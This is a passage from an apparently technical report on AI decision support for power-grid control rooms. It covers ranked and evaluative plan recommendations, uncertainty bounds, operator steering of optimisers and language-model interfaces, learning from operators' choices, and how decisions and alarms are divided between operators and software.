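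Miller accepts that comparing options takes time and effort. He expects people to like evaluative AI less than a simple recommendation, and considers it best for decisions that are important, infrequent and not rushed. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) includes critical infrastructure among the suitable fields, also on the condition that the user has time to explore. Operators have that time during evening planning, but may not when a line is at 120 percent of its limit.

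There are some good replies. Miller points out that software can shorten the list, and cites research in which people who could explore their options visually made faster and more accurate decisions. Reading several plans should also be compared with what operators do now. In the TenneT overload described earlier, the operator simulated two ways to reroute the power and rejected both. Reading four plans with their scores might well have been quicker. Operators can also study plans in advance, as they do with TenneT's shortlist, so they have less to read in an emergency.

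It is not yet settled whether people decide better with evaluative AI. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people using it made more accurate decisions but underrelied on it slightly more. For an urgent overload, a sensible compromise is a very short list of familiar plans that the operator still has time to carry out.

### Recommendations from reinforcement learning

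Reinforcement learning can provide suggestions within seconds because most of the computing happens earlier, during training. In training, a program called an agent practises on a simulated grid, receives rewards for keeping lines within their limits and gradually learns which actions work.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) adapted an agent designed for autonomous control to advise operators instead. When the simulated grid is heading for an overload, the agent searches for remedies and produces a ranked list in less than three seconds. The operator can simulate each suggestion before confirming one.

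Learned agents can also plan ahead. In a 2022 paper, Viebahn and colleagues compared a reinforcement-learning agent with a simpler, non-learning "greedy" program on a future scenario for the Dutch grid with much more solar power. The greedy program calculated the effect of every possible single change at each moment and chose the best, but it could not remove all the overloads. Because the reinforcement-learning agent took later hours into account, it removed them all by reconfiguring two or three substations.

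The system by Fuxjäger and colleagues has a setting between 0 and 1 for the operator's preference between redispatch and switching. They tested it on 246 simulated days with congestion. At 0, the agent used only redispatch and left 0.7 percent of the original congestion. At 1, it used only switching and left 5.2 percent. At 0.5, it left 0.4 percent, using a fifth as much redispatch as at 0 and a little over half as much switching as at 1.

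Such a setting is easy to use, but an operator cannot tell from a slider's position how much effect it will have. Moving it from 0 to 0.25 reduced redispatch by only about 4 percent, while moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 removed a further 75 percent of the starting amount. A table of finished plans, like the one in GridOptions, shows the trade-offs of each plan. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) combines the two approaches by training a set of agents with different priorities for operators to choose from, but its test grid had only five nodes.

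A ranked list also draws attention to its first entry, so it has some of the same problems as a single recommendation. Learned agents can fail, too. As of 2022, the best entrants in RTE's competitions for grid-control software failed in over 30 percent of the test scenarios. Later agents may well be better, but an operator would still need to simulate a suggestion before using it.

### Attaching uncertainty to an option

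A table of plans, like a task card, can make an uncertain forecast look reliable. The simplest remedy is to test each plan against other forecasts. Fuxjäger and colleagues drew up switching plans for one forecast, then changed the wind either by 10 percent everywhere or by 25 percent in opposite directions in the east and west. More than 75 percent of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with potentially disastrous overloads. The assistant should show this risk next to the individual plan, because an average over all the plans would hide it.

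Testing a few alternative forecasts doesn't show how likely each one is. Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the true value at least a chosen share of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GridOptions predicted the worst loading under a plan on 99 past evenings, and engineers later recalculated each loading with the actual generation and consumption. They subtract each predicted loading from the recalculated one and sort the 99 errors from lowest to highest. For a 90 percent upper bound, they take the 90th error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 7 percentage points, a plan with a predicted loading of 94 percent gets an upper bound of 101 percent, so the operator can see that it might exceed the limit even though its predicted loading looked safe.

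The method guarantees a probability of at least 90 percent that the true loading will be at or below the bound, provided that the new day is exchangeable with the past ones. This roughly means that the new day comes from the same mix of conditions and that the order of the days does not matter. The guarantee holds even with a limited number of past cases and for any prediction model, although a poor model produces wide ranges. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) uses the method to set bounds on power outages for each region and for the whole system.

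However, the 90 percent guarantee is an average over days and doesn't apply to tomorrow in particular. For example, if 900 of 1,000 evenings are calm and 100 are stormy, the bound could hold on 846 of the calm evenings and 54 of the stormy ones. That meets the guarantee overall, but the bound holds on only 54 percent of stormy evenings, so an operator who can see a storm coming should not rely on the 90 percent figure. Engineers can calculate separate bounds for stormy days, but they will have fewer past cases to work with and must decide in advance what counts as a storm.

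Choosing between plans weakens the guarantee further. If 20 plans each have a 90 percent bound on loading, an average of two will exceed their bounds. The operator will favour the plan with the lowest bound, which is also more likely than the others to have had its loading underestimated by the model. The chosen plan's loading can therefore exceed its bound more than 10 percent of the time. A new solar park can also weaken the guarantee, because the model's past errors may no longer represent its future ones.

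Utilities should therefore check how often the bounds have held. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) reports that several methods with a 90 percent reliability target achieved between about 77 and 93 percent. A note such as "held on 14 of the last 20 windy days" would probably help an operator more than the 90 percent target.

### How widely grid operators use topology optimisation

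Grid companies have a strong financial reason to adopt these tools. Redispatch added €5.4 billion to electricity costs in the EU in 2025, according to figures that Bannmüller and colleagues cite. But the tools are still new. The broadest survey, NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* from October 2025, drew on published material and interviews with six suppliers and nine TSOs. It found that 13 TSOs were using partly developed tools and that no TSO had fully built one into its control systems.

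Both findings can be true because the tools are mostly used for operational planning. Typically, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room, so the operators may never use the software themselves. No tool in the survey could automatically and accurately handle line loadings, voltage and stability together at scale.

Estimates of the savings vary widely. One North American grid saved $100 million in congestion costs with a supplier's tool. NESO estimates that considering two or three switching actions at a time could save Britain 1 to 3 percent of balancing costs, or up to about £75 million a year. Some university studies suggest savings of up to 50 percent of the cost of managing grid constraints, but these would require more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

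Trials have continued since the survey. In May 2026, Westerbeck and colleagues reported that planners at two European TSOs were evaluating ToOp. Bannmüller and colleagues identify the companies testing it as Germany's 50Hertz and Belgium's Elia. For Britain, NESO recommends a first version by March 2028, which would cover the whole national grid but only address line overloads, and a complete version by April 2036.

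## How operators correct, steer and teach the assistant

Operators can steer an assistant by adding a constraint to the current search. They can also teach it if engineers train the software on many of the operators' decisions to improve later answers. Researchers have working prototypes for steering. They also have methods and simulator results for teaching, but little evidence from operators at work.

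### Building a plan in stages

Koster and colleagues describe how operators could steer the assistant at three time horizons before real time. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, operators thought aloud as they made decisions. Their choices depended heavily on how reliable the forecast was and how much time they had, and the forecast improves as the time to act runs out. A few hours ahead, an operator has a fair idea of the problem and still has time to go back and forth with the assistant several times.

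The intraday pattern is designed for that situation. The substation names and line loadings below are invented, but the steps follow the published sequence:

1. The assistant shows that a line will probably reach 125 percent of its limit in the late afternoon if another element fails. The operator decides to prepare several measures that can follow one another, because the forecast may still change.
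2. The operator reads the first set of plans and notices that one configuration of substation North appears in most of the effective ones. That change alone brings the loading down to 112 percent.
3. The operator wants less congestion, but also a simple plan. They fix North in that configuration and request a new search for a second substation.
4. The assistant returns its results with a recommendation. Changing South as well would bring the loading to 103 percent. The operator examines the congestion that remains.
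5. The operator fixes both substations and requests another search, this time to cover the uncertainty in the forecast. The assistant shows results for two scenarios.
6. The operator adopts the set of staggered plans. The software repeats the calculation with each new forecast and alerts the operator when the plans become less effective.

Staggering lets the operator put off part of the decision. They can switch North early in the afternoon, then switch South only if the next forecast still shows a need to.

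Choosing one substation at a time also reduces the number of calculations. In the Dutch example from the previous section, three rounds that each add one substation need at most about 600 calculations, compared with about 600,000 for a search of all three-substation changes. However, a search in stages will probably miss a pair of changes that work well together if neither helps much alone. When there is time, it makes sense to run the full search as well.

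### The real-time and day-ahead patterns

In the real-time pattern, an element has just failed and the grid is outside its safety limits. The assistant signals the urgency. The operator looks at the plans the software had already prepared for this failure, then requests a quick check with the latest data. Because one element is already out, the check covers the loss of a second one (N−2). The operator sets a five-minute limit and restricts the search to one region, mostly to get results sooner. The assistant shows the results with their trade-offs, and the operator picks a plan.

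The day-ahead pattern starts from conflicting forecasts. The operator selects two that differ in a relevant way and asks the assistant to search for plans under each. The searches suggest different plans, so the operator has the assistant test each forecast's plans against the other forecast. A plan that helps under both becomes the base, and further rounds add to it. The operator then waits and monitors the plan, because no action is needed yet.

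Koster and colleagues designed the patterns using the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021 for describing work that people and automated systems share. The framework places each step on a timeline and marks it as a perception, decision or action by the person or the AI. It assigns each step to one of six levels, from the equipment up to the overall understanding of the situation.

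| Level | Example in congestion management |
|---|---|
| Frames | Recognising the situation as congestion, a voltage problem or maintenance |
| Goals | Avoiding overloads, having a backup plan |
| Values | Weighing safety against cost, or the operator's own workload |
| Generic | A substation reconfiguration that operators can adapt and reuse |
| Implementation | A specific sequence of actions and the limits on it |
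| Physical | A breaker's position, or the phone call that orders a switching step |

The real-time pattern focuses on the lower levels, the intraday pattern on values, and the day-ahead pattern on goals and frames. A screen that accepts only breaker positions would therefore work for the real-time pattern, but an operator couldn't use it to request a comparison of two forecasts.

The framework also shows a gap between an operator's reason and what the software receives. In step 3 above, the operator decides at the level of values, weighing less congestion against a simpler plan, but acts at the physical level by fixing the configuration for North. The software records only the configuration. The missing reason matters little for the next search but a great deal to anyone who later wants to train a model on the record.

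All three patterns are designs. The paper includes a sketch of an interface, with a panel for tracking the many searches an operator might start, but no test in which operators used it to manage congestion. Koster gathered expert feedback on the final design, which can identify confusing steps but doesn't establish whether an operator under pressure would complete three rounds or stop after one.

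### Reoptimisation with an operator's edits

RWTH Aachen University has a working prototype of an optimiser that operators can steer. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues presented it at a symposium in Graz in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (2026). The paper lists 14 kinds of constraint that a switching plan must satisfy. The optimiser's mathematical model can directly include only four, among them current and voltage limits and scheduled outages. The prototype leaves the other ten to the operator's judgement, including short-circuit currents, wear on the switches, staff availability and the order of the switching steps.

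After an initial run, the operator can confirm an action, edit it, forbid it or add another. For each hour, the next run works in one of three modes. "Static" keeps the topology as the operator set it, "selective" lets the optimiser choose from a shortlist, and "full" reopens every option. Repeated rounds are practical because the software reuses most of its earlier results and recalculates the slowest part only for edited topologies.

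The researchers tried this on a 120-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point in the network) modelled on the German grid expected in 2037. Over 12 hours, switching improved the optimiser's objective, which is mainly cost, by 47.3 percent compared with a run without switching. But the schedule contained 76 switching actions, which they did not expect any grid company to accept.

From the sixth hour on, the optimiser's schedule alternated between two topologies. The researchers suspected the two were nearly equivalent, so they ran the whole period with each one fixed. Neither made the objective more than 0.5 percent worse, and they kept the better one. They then removed two more changes in the early hours and replaced the configuration of one substation. The final schedule had 10 switching actions instead of 76, and its objective was 0.2 percent worse than the optimiser's.

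The edited schedule used a topology that was not among the optimiser's options, so rerunning the original search could not have produced it. This is good evidence that the benefit of a few edits can far outweigh the effort of making them, but it comes from a single 12-hour case in which the researchers played the operator. GridOptions, which penalises switching, would probably have started with a schedule that had less switching, so edits would have improved it less. The prototype does not yet display short-circuit currents or the power flows that would follow the most serious failures, and an operator would have to check both before approving an edit.

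### A sentence as a constraint

Selecting a busbar on a diagram works well when the operator knows exactly what to change, but other requests are easier to put into words. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) gives the example of finding the weakest transmission corridor under stress, which is easy to request but hard to write as an optimisation problem.

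A language model can translate such a sentence for other software. Suppose an operator types, "Leave South alone until the crew finishes at six." A cautious design would handle it like this:

1. The language model fills in a fixed form: substation South, no switching, from now until 18:00, mandatory.
2. Ordinary software checks that the substation exists and that the times and units make sense.
3. A solver searches for plans under the new constraint.
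4. A simulator recalculates the best plans with a full power flow.
5. The screen shows the completed form beside the results, so the operator can see how the software interpreted the sentence.

*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) describes a system that covers most of these steps for a related task, deciding which power plants should run at which hours. A solver calculates the schedule because language models that write schedules directly often break limits or miss cheaper solutions. If a check fails or the solver finds no solution, the language model receives the error and revises the data or constraints, for up to five rounds.

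Automatic repair is risky when an operator is steering, because the software could make an unsolvable problem solvable by dropping a constraint the operator asked for, such as keeping the crew's substation untouched. Hu and colleagues compare the final schedule with the user's description, which should catch many such cases. In a control room, though, the software should report that the request has no solution and let the operator decide what to give up.

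The simulator catches a different kind of error. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that disconnects a line on a simulated grid, calculates the power flow and finds the voltage too high at two buses. It lowers the generators' voltage settings, then reruns the calculation and confirms that no violations remain. The check is reliable because its result depends on physics and is unaffected by the language model's wording.

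But a plan can satisfy the physics and still ignore what the operator meant. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which deals with optimisation in general, lists ways in which a stated requirement can go wrong. With invented grid examples, four of them look like this:

| Error | The operator's request | The resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | Keep at least 50 MW in reserve | Keep at most 50 MW in reserve |
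| Wrong period | No switching in South until 18:00 | No switching in South for 18 hours |
| Preference treated as a rule | Avoid South if possible | Never switch in South |
| Missing constraint | Leave South alone and open at most two couplers | Leave South alone |

*OptArgus* (2026) describes the problem as a constraint that is still present but no longer expresses the same rule. A plan that switches the crew's substation will pass a power-flow simulation as long as every line stays within its limits. This is why the fifth step matters, even though it takes the operator a few seconds to read.

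### How often language models get grid tasks right

Published success rates range from below 30 percent to 100 percent, mostly because the tasks differ. Hu and colleagues report success in all their test scenarios using GPT-4, now an old model. Their example input already contains a table of generators and the hourly demand, and every scenario is the same well-known type of problem.

*ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets harder tasks. Its 121 test cases require changes to optimal power flow, the standard calculation for finding the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits. Some requests state the change, such as a 10 percent increase in the load at one bus. In others, the model has to infer it, for instance by lowering the limits on lines that sag in a heatwave. The most difficult requests also add new kinds of constraint. Leading models scored over 90 percent on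 earlier, more general benchmarks and below 30 percent on this one. An operator can avoid much of the difficulty by stating the number, so a control-room tool should ask for it when it is missing.

Choosing an existing tool is easier than rewriting a model. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* tested an assistant that selects an analysis tool and fills in its settings. Other software does the calculations and inserts every number into the answer. With a small language model that a grid company could run on its own computers, the assistant chose the right tool in 96.5 percent of the relevant runs and completed 93.7 percent of all 590 runs. The full system completed 92.5 percent of the ordinary analysis tasks. A version with fixed rules instead of a language model completed 77 percent of them and failed every task that needed several steps.

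At a success rate of 93.7 percent, an operator who makes 20 similar requests in a shift should expect about one failure. Most failures would be easy to notice, but in three test runs the operator's request covered two lines and the assistant proposed an action for only one. A busy operator could approve that without noticing the omission. *PowerDAG* (2026) identifies another hard-to-notice failure in earlier systems for local grids, where a tool runs before something it depends on is ready and gives no error.

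The best recent result comes from *AgentiGrid* (2026), in which an assistant tested with four language models issued the correct simulation commands in all 120 sessions of a simple task.

Language models did much worse when they had to direct a search themselves. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave them a small grid with 1,035 possible double outages and had them look for the 20 worst, with each model allowed to test only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of the 20 on average, with large differences between versions of the grid, and three smaller models found and reported between 1 and 8 percent. A simple script that tested the outages involving the most heavily loaded lines found 52 percent. The language models had a tool that ranked outages the same way, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by using it. None of the models tried redispatch to reduce the overloads,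 although they could have.

Newer models may well do better. For now, the results support the division of labour in the five steps above, in which the language model translates the request and conventional software searches for the answer.

### From choices to preferences

Steering leaves a record. Each time an operator picks one plan over another, the choice contains some information about what operators value, and software can use it to rank the next list. This requires a formula that connects choices to the quality of plans. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard one in statistics, gives every plan a score *s* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

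P(operator prefers B to D) = e^s(B) / (e^s(B) + e^s(D)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(B) − s(D)))

The formula gives 50 percent for equal scores, 75 percent for a lead of 1.1 and 90 percent for a lead of 2.2, so it allows for operators who do not always choose the same way.

The earlier example included plans A (do nothing, 30 MW of overload left), B (two switching steps, 10 MW left) and D (five steps, none left). Suppose operators chose B over D on 15 of 20 evenings, and B over A on 18 of 20 other evenings. Those shares are 75 and 90 percent, so B's score has to be 1.1 above D's and 2.2 above A's.

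To apply this to new plans, engineers can assume that a score falls by a fixed amount for each megawatt of overload and another for each switching step. Only 0.22 per megawatt and 1.1 per step fit both results, so one step counts as much as 5 MW of overload. The software can then predict choices that operators have not made, for example that they would prefer D to A 75 percent of the time. With more plans and more evenings, no pair of amounts will fit perfectly, so the software uses the pair that makes the recorded choices most probable.

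The preferences used for training can come from a calculation instead of people. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to propose which lines to open when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. It uses direct preference optimisation, a training method based on the Bradley–Terry formula, and ranks the plans with a voltage calculation. Engineers can generate as many consistent rankings as they need this way, but the rankings reflect only what the calculation includes.

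### Learning methods in AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET has tried several ways of learning from examples and preferences. The most direct is imitation learning, in which engineers collect pairs of situations and actions, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. Conventional labels mark one action as correct and all others as wrong, which suits switching badly because several plans are often nearly equally good. The project's researchers used soft labels, which can divide the credit among several actions, for instance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), by Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, describes the method. According to CORDIS, the resulting agent outperformed deep reinforcement learning, though the progress report doesn't give the margin.

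A model trained by imitation also copies the bad habits of whoever supplied the examples. A small error can take the grid into a state that none of the examples cover, where the model's next suggestion may be worse.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate the goal behind an operator's actions, so that software can pursue it in new situations. But many goals can explain the same behaviour. An operator who picks B from the three plans above could be treating one switching step as equivalent to anything between about 3.3 and 10 MW of overload, since B has the lowest total throughout that range.

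*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), listed on CORDIS, is a project paper on how imperfect experts can help resolve this ambiguity. In the example, suppose a trainee picks D, and a supervisor judges it worse than B by at most the equivalent of 3 MW. D's total then exceeds B's by no more than 3 MW, so a step is worth at most about 4.3 MW. This narrows the possible range from 3.3–10 MW to 3.3–4.3 MW. A record of decent but imperfect decisions can therefore be more informative than the expert's choice alone, provided someone can judge how imperfect they were.

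The project also used preferences more directly, through the multi-objective agents described in the previous section, which let operators choose between priorities. For air traffic, researchers also developed an interactive evolutionary method for dividing airspace into sectors. Its algorithm, CMA-ES, generates a batch of candidate solutions, evaluates them and shifts the next batch towards the best. In an interactive version, a person's judgement helps to guide that shift. CORDIS says the method gives people transparency and control but includes no measurements of either.

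None of these results, as CORDIS reports them, comes from an assistant that learned from operators on shift. Part of the work continues in *AINETUS*, an LF Energy open-source project at the early "Sandbox" stage.

### What a rejection can mean

The Bradley–Terry example assumed that operators chose between plans because of overload and switching. If the operators also compared A with B on another 20 evenings while a crew was working in North, they would choose A every time, because plan B needs switching in North. They would then have chosen B on only 18 of the 40 evenings in the combined record.

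The best fit is now about 0.04 per megawatt and 0.5 per step, so a switching step appears to be worth 12.5 MW of overload instead of 5. With those values, doing nothing ranks above B, so the assistant would start putting "do nothing" first on ordinary evenings, when there is no crew in the substation and most operators want B. The fit changed because the record left out the reason for the operators' choices, even though their preferences stayed the same.

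Gardner and colleagues leave ten constraints to operators' judgement, and any of them could be another reason to reject a plan. An operator may also reject a plan because the forecast looks wrong, because a colleague has already dealt with the problem, or because there is no time to read it. Some of these reasons should change the ranking, some mean that the data should be corrected, and some have no bearing on the plan's quality.

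The obvious remedy is to have operators record a reason for each rejection, ideally with one click on a short list. Engineers can then exclude the evenings with the crew or include the crew in the model. The list will be incomplete, and a hurried operator may click whatever is at the top. Fewer rejections with reliable reasons, collected in a calm review after the shift, may therefore be more useful than thousands with doubtful ones.

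### When operators disagree

Operators also have different priorities. Suppose one operator treats a switching step as equal to 1 MW of overload and always ranks the plans D, B, A, while another treats it as equal to 20 MW and always ranks them A, B, D. If their choices are pooled and each makes the same number, every plan wins exactly half of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three plans the same score, and the fitted weights for overload and switching are both zero. This makes two operators with strong but opposite preferences look indifferent to both overload and switching.

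Scoring plans separately for each operator would avoid averaging conflicting preferences, but each set of scores would rest on less data, and the recommended plan might change at shift handover even if the grid had not. If operators disagree about how much risk or wear the company should accept, averaging their choices seems the wrong way to settle it. The company should set that trade-off openly and use the operators' choices to find where its policy fails.

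### How errors reinforce themselves

An assistant influences the choices that engineers later use to train it. Suppose plans A and B are equally good, but operators choose whichever is listed first 60 percent of the time because they read it first. If the assistant happens to list B first, B's Bradley–Terry score, calculated from those choices, will be about 0.4 higher than A's. The retrained assistant then lists B first again, and the next set of choices seems to confirm B's lead. Plans that the assistant leaves off the list are at a greater disadvantage, because operators can't choose them and the record therefore never includes evidence in their favour.

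There seems to be no published measurement of this effect in a control room. A sensible precaution is to record what the operator saw and in what order, and to vary the order of plans that pass every safety check and score almost the same. Acceptances also need careful weighting, because an operator who opens two plans, compares their loadings and chooses one provides much more information than one who accepts the first row within three seconds.

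Even carefully written feedback can mislead a model in training. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, trained an agent to set generator outputs and voltages. A language model scored the agent's decisions against written operating rules, and the training process added the scores to a physics-based reward. Each score applied until the next one, so a single bad score could affect many training steps. The language model sometimes underrated serious violations, and the number of violations, which had been falling, then rose.

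In another version, experts reviewed doubtful scores and could either correct one score or rewrite the scoring guide for all later ones. On a 30-bus grid, the finished agent violated 7.4 percent of limits without the language model, 4.3 percent with it and 2.5 percent with expert corrections as well. On a 118-bus grid, the figures were 9.6, 9.3 and 8.3 percent, a much smaller improvement. The expert corrections also raised generation costs by about 10 percent on the small grid and 25 percent on the large one, compared with the uncorrected scores.

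The direction of the result is plausible, but Tu and colleagues used a fixed random seed and tested the trained agents on only 10 simulated days. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results from one training run to the next, so some of the gap may be due to chance. An agent that still violates 2.5 percent of its limits would also need a separate check on every action.

### Testing a retrained assistant

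A retrained assistant needs new tests, because it may do better in situations like those where operators rejected its plans last month but worse in a rare storm that the old version handled well.

The number of tests needed is easy to underestimate. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* uses a standard formula for a system that has passed every test. After *n* passes, the lowest success rate compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence is 0.05^(1/n), which is 97 percent for 100 passes. Supporting a success rate of at least 99 percent takes about 300 passes without a failure, and the count starts again with each new version.

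Engineers can easily rerun the same 300 cases in a simulator each time, but the formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real operation. Thirty variations of the same overload provide far less evidence than 30 different overloads, and a team that keeps adjusting its model until it passes a fixed set of tests will eventually fit the model to those tests. Some cases should therefore stay hidden from the developers, and each update should add new cases from recent months to the tests.

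It would also help to compare the old and new versions on the same past evenings and have operators review the cases where the top plan changed. The new version can then run for a few weeks with its suggestions recorded but not shown. If it does worse, the company keeps the old one.

The amount of testing needed depends on what the assistant's learning can change. If operators' choices affect only the order of plans that have already passed a full power-flow and N−1 check, a bad update will waste time or money and may push a useful plan too far down the list for anyone to see. If their choices can alter line limits, the safety checks or which events appear on the screen, a bad update can hide a danger. Engineers should keep those parts out of the training loop and change them only by hand.

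## How decisions are divided between operator and AI

A company that uses an AI assistant has to decide whether the operator or the software starts an exchange, chooses an action and carries it out during a shift. The same party need not do all three. For example, the software might detect a coming overload and alert the operator, who picks a switching plan that the software then executes. Or the operator might spot the overload first, ask the software for plans and carry one out by phone.

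### AI4REALNET's three modes

For the AI4REALNET project, Leyli-abadi and colleagues defined three modes of working, which differ mainly in who chooses and who acts.

In the first mode, human control with AI assistance, the software can gather and combine information and recommend a specific action, but the operator carries out everything. Leyli-abadi and colleagues place GridOptions in this mode. An operator who followed the tool's top plan every evening would still be in this mode, because the definition depends on who acts, not on who proposes the plan.

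In joint decision-making, the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently, so they have to keep each other informed. For example, if a signal fails on a busy line, a dispatcher might hold a freight train in a siding while the software sends a regional train into the same siding to let an express pass. Either measure would work alone, but together they would block the line. The term also covers arrangements in which the AI only gives specific advice, which the operator accepts, rejects or modifies.

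Under full AI control, the software runs simple functions that the operator combines to complete a task. Operators can understand what each function does without knowing how it works inside. One function might keep every line in a region below 95 percent of its limit. If something fails, the operator must be able to switch to less automation, down to the individual controls. In the railway version that Mussi and colleagues describe, the software monitors trains and tracks, detects problems, then decides and acts by itself. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the priority of different trains or the delay that triggers a new plan.

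Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't think any single division suits every task. They recommend moving slowly, and want GridOptions to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced mode with it.

### EASA's levels and the grades of train automation

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, set out its own scale in guidance from March 2024. At Level 1, the AI supports a person who takes the decisions and carries out all the actions. At Level 2, the AI can select and carry out actions, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the AI has full authority, with either a person monitoring remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B).

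EASA wrote these levels for aviation, so applying them to a control room is an approximation:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who carries it out | AI4REALNET mode | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software lists plans, operator picks one and does the switching | Operator | Operator | Human control | 1 |
| Software gives specific advice, operator accepts or modifies it and acts | Operator | Operator | Joint | 1 |
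| Software proposes, operator confirms, software executes | Operator | Software | Joint | 2 |
| Software acts, operator oversees and can override at any time | Software | Software | Full AI control | 2 |
| Software acts with full authority, someone monitors remotely | Software | Software | Full AI control | 3A |
| Software acts, nobody is involved | Software | Software | None | 3B |

The two scales divide the middle range differently. AI4REALNET's "joint" category covers parts of EASA's Levels 1 and 2, because EASA separates those levels by whether the tool carries out the action. Adding a button that sends an approved plan to the switches can therefore move a tool up a level, even though the operator makes the same decisions as before. "Full AI control" covers parts of Levels 2 and 3. This difference is more serious, because EASA holds the user accountable at Level 2 but leaves accountability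 open at Level 3. AI4REALNET has no equivalent of Level 3B, because its definition always includes a human fallback.

Railways use grades of automation, from GoA0 (manual driving with no automatic protection) through GoA2 (semi-automatic) to GoA4 (unattended), which Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, describes as automatic control with no staff on board. These grades describe how a train is driven, so they can't simply be added to the table. A dispatcher could reschedule GoA4 trains entirely by hand, and dispatching software could reroute trains with drivers. In their 2020 paper, Marot and colleagues consider an assistant closest to GoA2, but object that the grades lead towards autonomy and leave out the interface and the teamwork among operators.

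### Who starts the exchange

These scales don't specify whether the assistant may speak first. In the CAB project, the assistant helps only when the operator asks. According to Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, the operator can then apply a recommendation or propose a different solution. In Marot and colleagues' 2020 design, either side can start the conversation, and neither controls all of it.

CAB's rule prevents interruptions and may also protect the operator's own judgement. Marot and colleagues list anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one sees, among the biases an assistant should help with. A recommendation that appears before the operator has looked at the problem could easily become the anchor. An operator who has to ask for the recommendation at least has time to form a view first.

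However, an operator with a mistaken view may see no reason to ask. The same list includes confirmation bias and ignoring unwelcome information, and CAB's rule does little against either. Marot and colleagues also cite research that found people and AI worked together more efficiently when both could start an exchange. An assistant that can do so can pass a case to the operator when it is uncertain. It can also report news that nobody would think to request, such as a line ready to reconnect after maintenance.

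Neither paper tests one rule against the other. CAB's designers chose their rule after workshops where operators discussed mock-ups. Such workshops are good for learning what would annoy operators, but they are a poor way to find out what operators would miss during a difficult shift. A reasonable compromise is for the software to give warnings automatically but show recommendations only when the operator asks.

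### An AI that has to call for help

When the AI operates part of the grid itself, it needs a way to start an exchange with the operator, because its plan may be failing while the operator attends to something else. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, built a competition around this problem. The competition is part of a series that RTE launched in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning for grids (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

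About 100 participants entered the competition. Their agents had to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps, while an opponent program disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. A run ended if any consumers lost power. Agents also had to raise an alarm ahead of time when they had little confidence in their actions, and to name which of three regions was in trouble. The alarms only counted towards the score; no person received them, and they had no effect on the grid.

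To discourage constant alarms, the designers gave the imaginary operator an attention budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. With a full budget, an agent can send three alarms in quick succession, but then has to wait about 16 hours to send another.

An agent that avoids a blackout gets 100 points for the week. If the grid fails without a valid alarm, it loses 200. An alarm is valid between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and the ideal is 35 minutes:

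score = 100 × (1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) / 25)²) × area factor

The area factor is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. (The published formula omits the square, but the published scores match only when it is included.) An alarm raised 45 minutes ahead earns 84 points if the region is right and 56 if it is wrong. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

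The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave valid warnings before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. But judging by the scores, only one of those nine alarms named the right region, so an operator who trusted the other eight would have looked in the wrong place first.

In six of the seven cases of missed warnings, the agent's best alarm came just ten minutes before the blackout, often because a major line had been lost shortly before. In the other case, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget.

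The winner used its budget more carefully, raising an alarm only if it found no sequence of up to four actions that would clear the overload. It averaged 0.63 alarms a day, compared with 0.78 for the runner-up. At that rate, it would still have raised about 83 alarms for eight failures over the roughly 132 days it kept the grid running. Some of these alarms probably concerned real problems that the agent then solved, but the operator would have had to look into those too.

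Marot and colleagues then tried a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. They tested it with an agent that never acted and one that searched hard for remedies, running each through 24 month-long scenarios. Every run ended in a blackout. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 runs with the passive agent but only 10 with the active one. Adding a simulation of further line failures raised these counts to 21 and 13.

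The passive agent is easier to predict because an overload that nobody deals with usually gets worse. The active agent clears many of the overloads that trigger the rule, so those alarms use up the budget unnecessarily, and its remaining failures have less visible causes. A better agent may therefore not solve the problem, because when an agent handles more situations by itself, it can also be harder to tell when it is about to fail.

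### When an alert is worth the interruption

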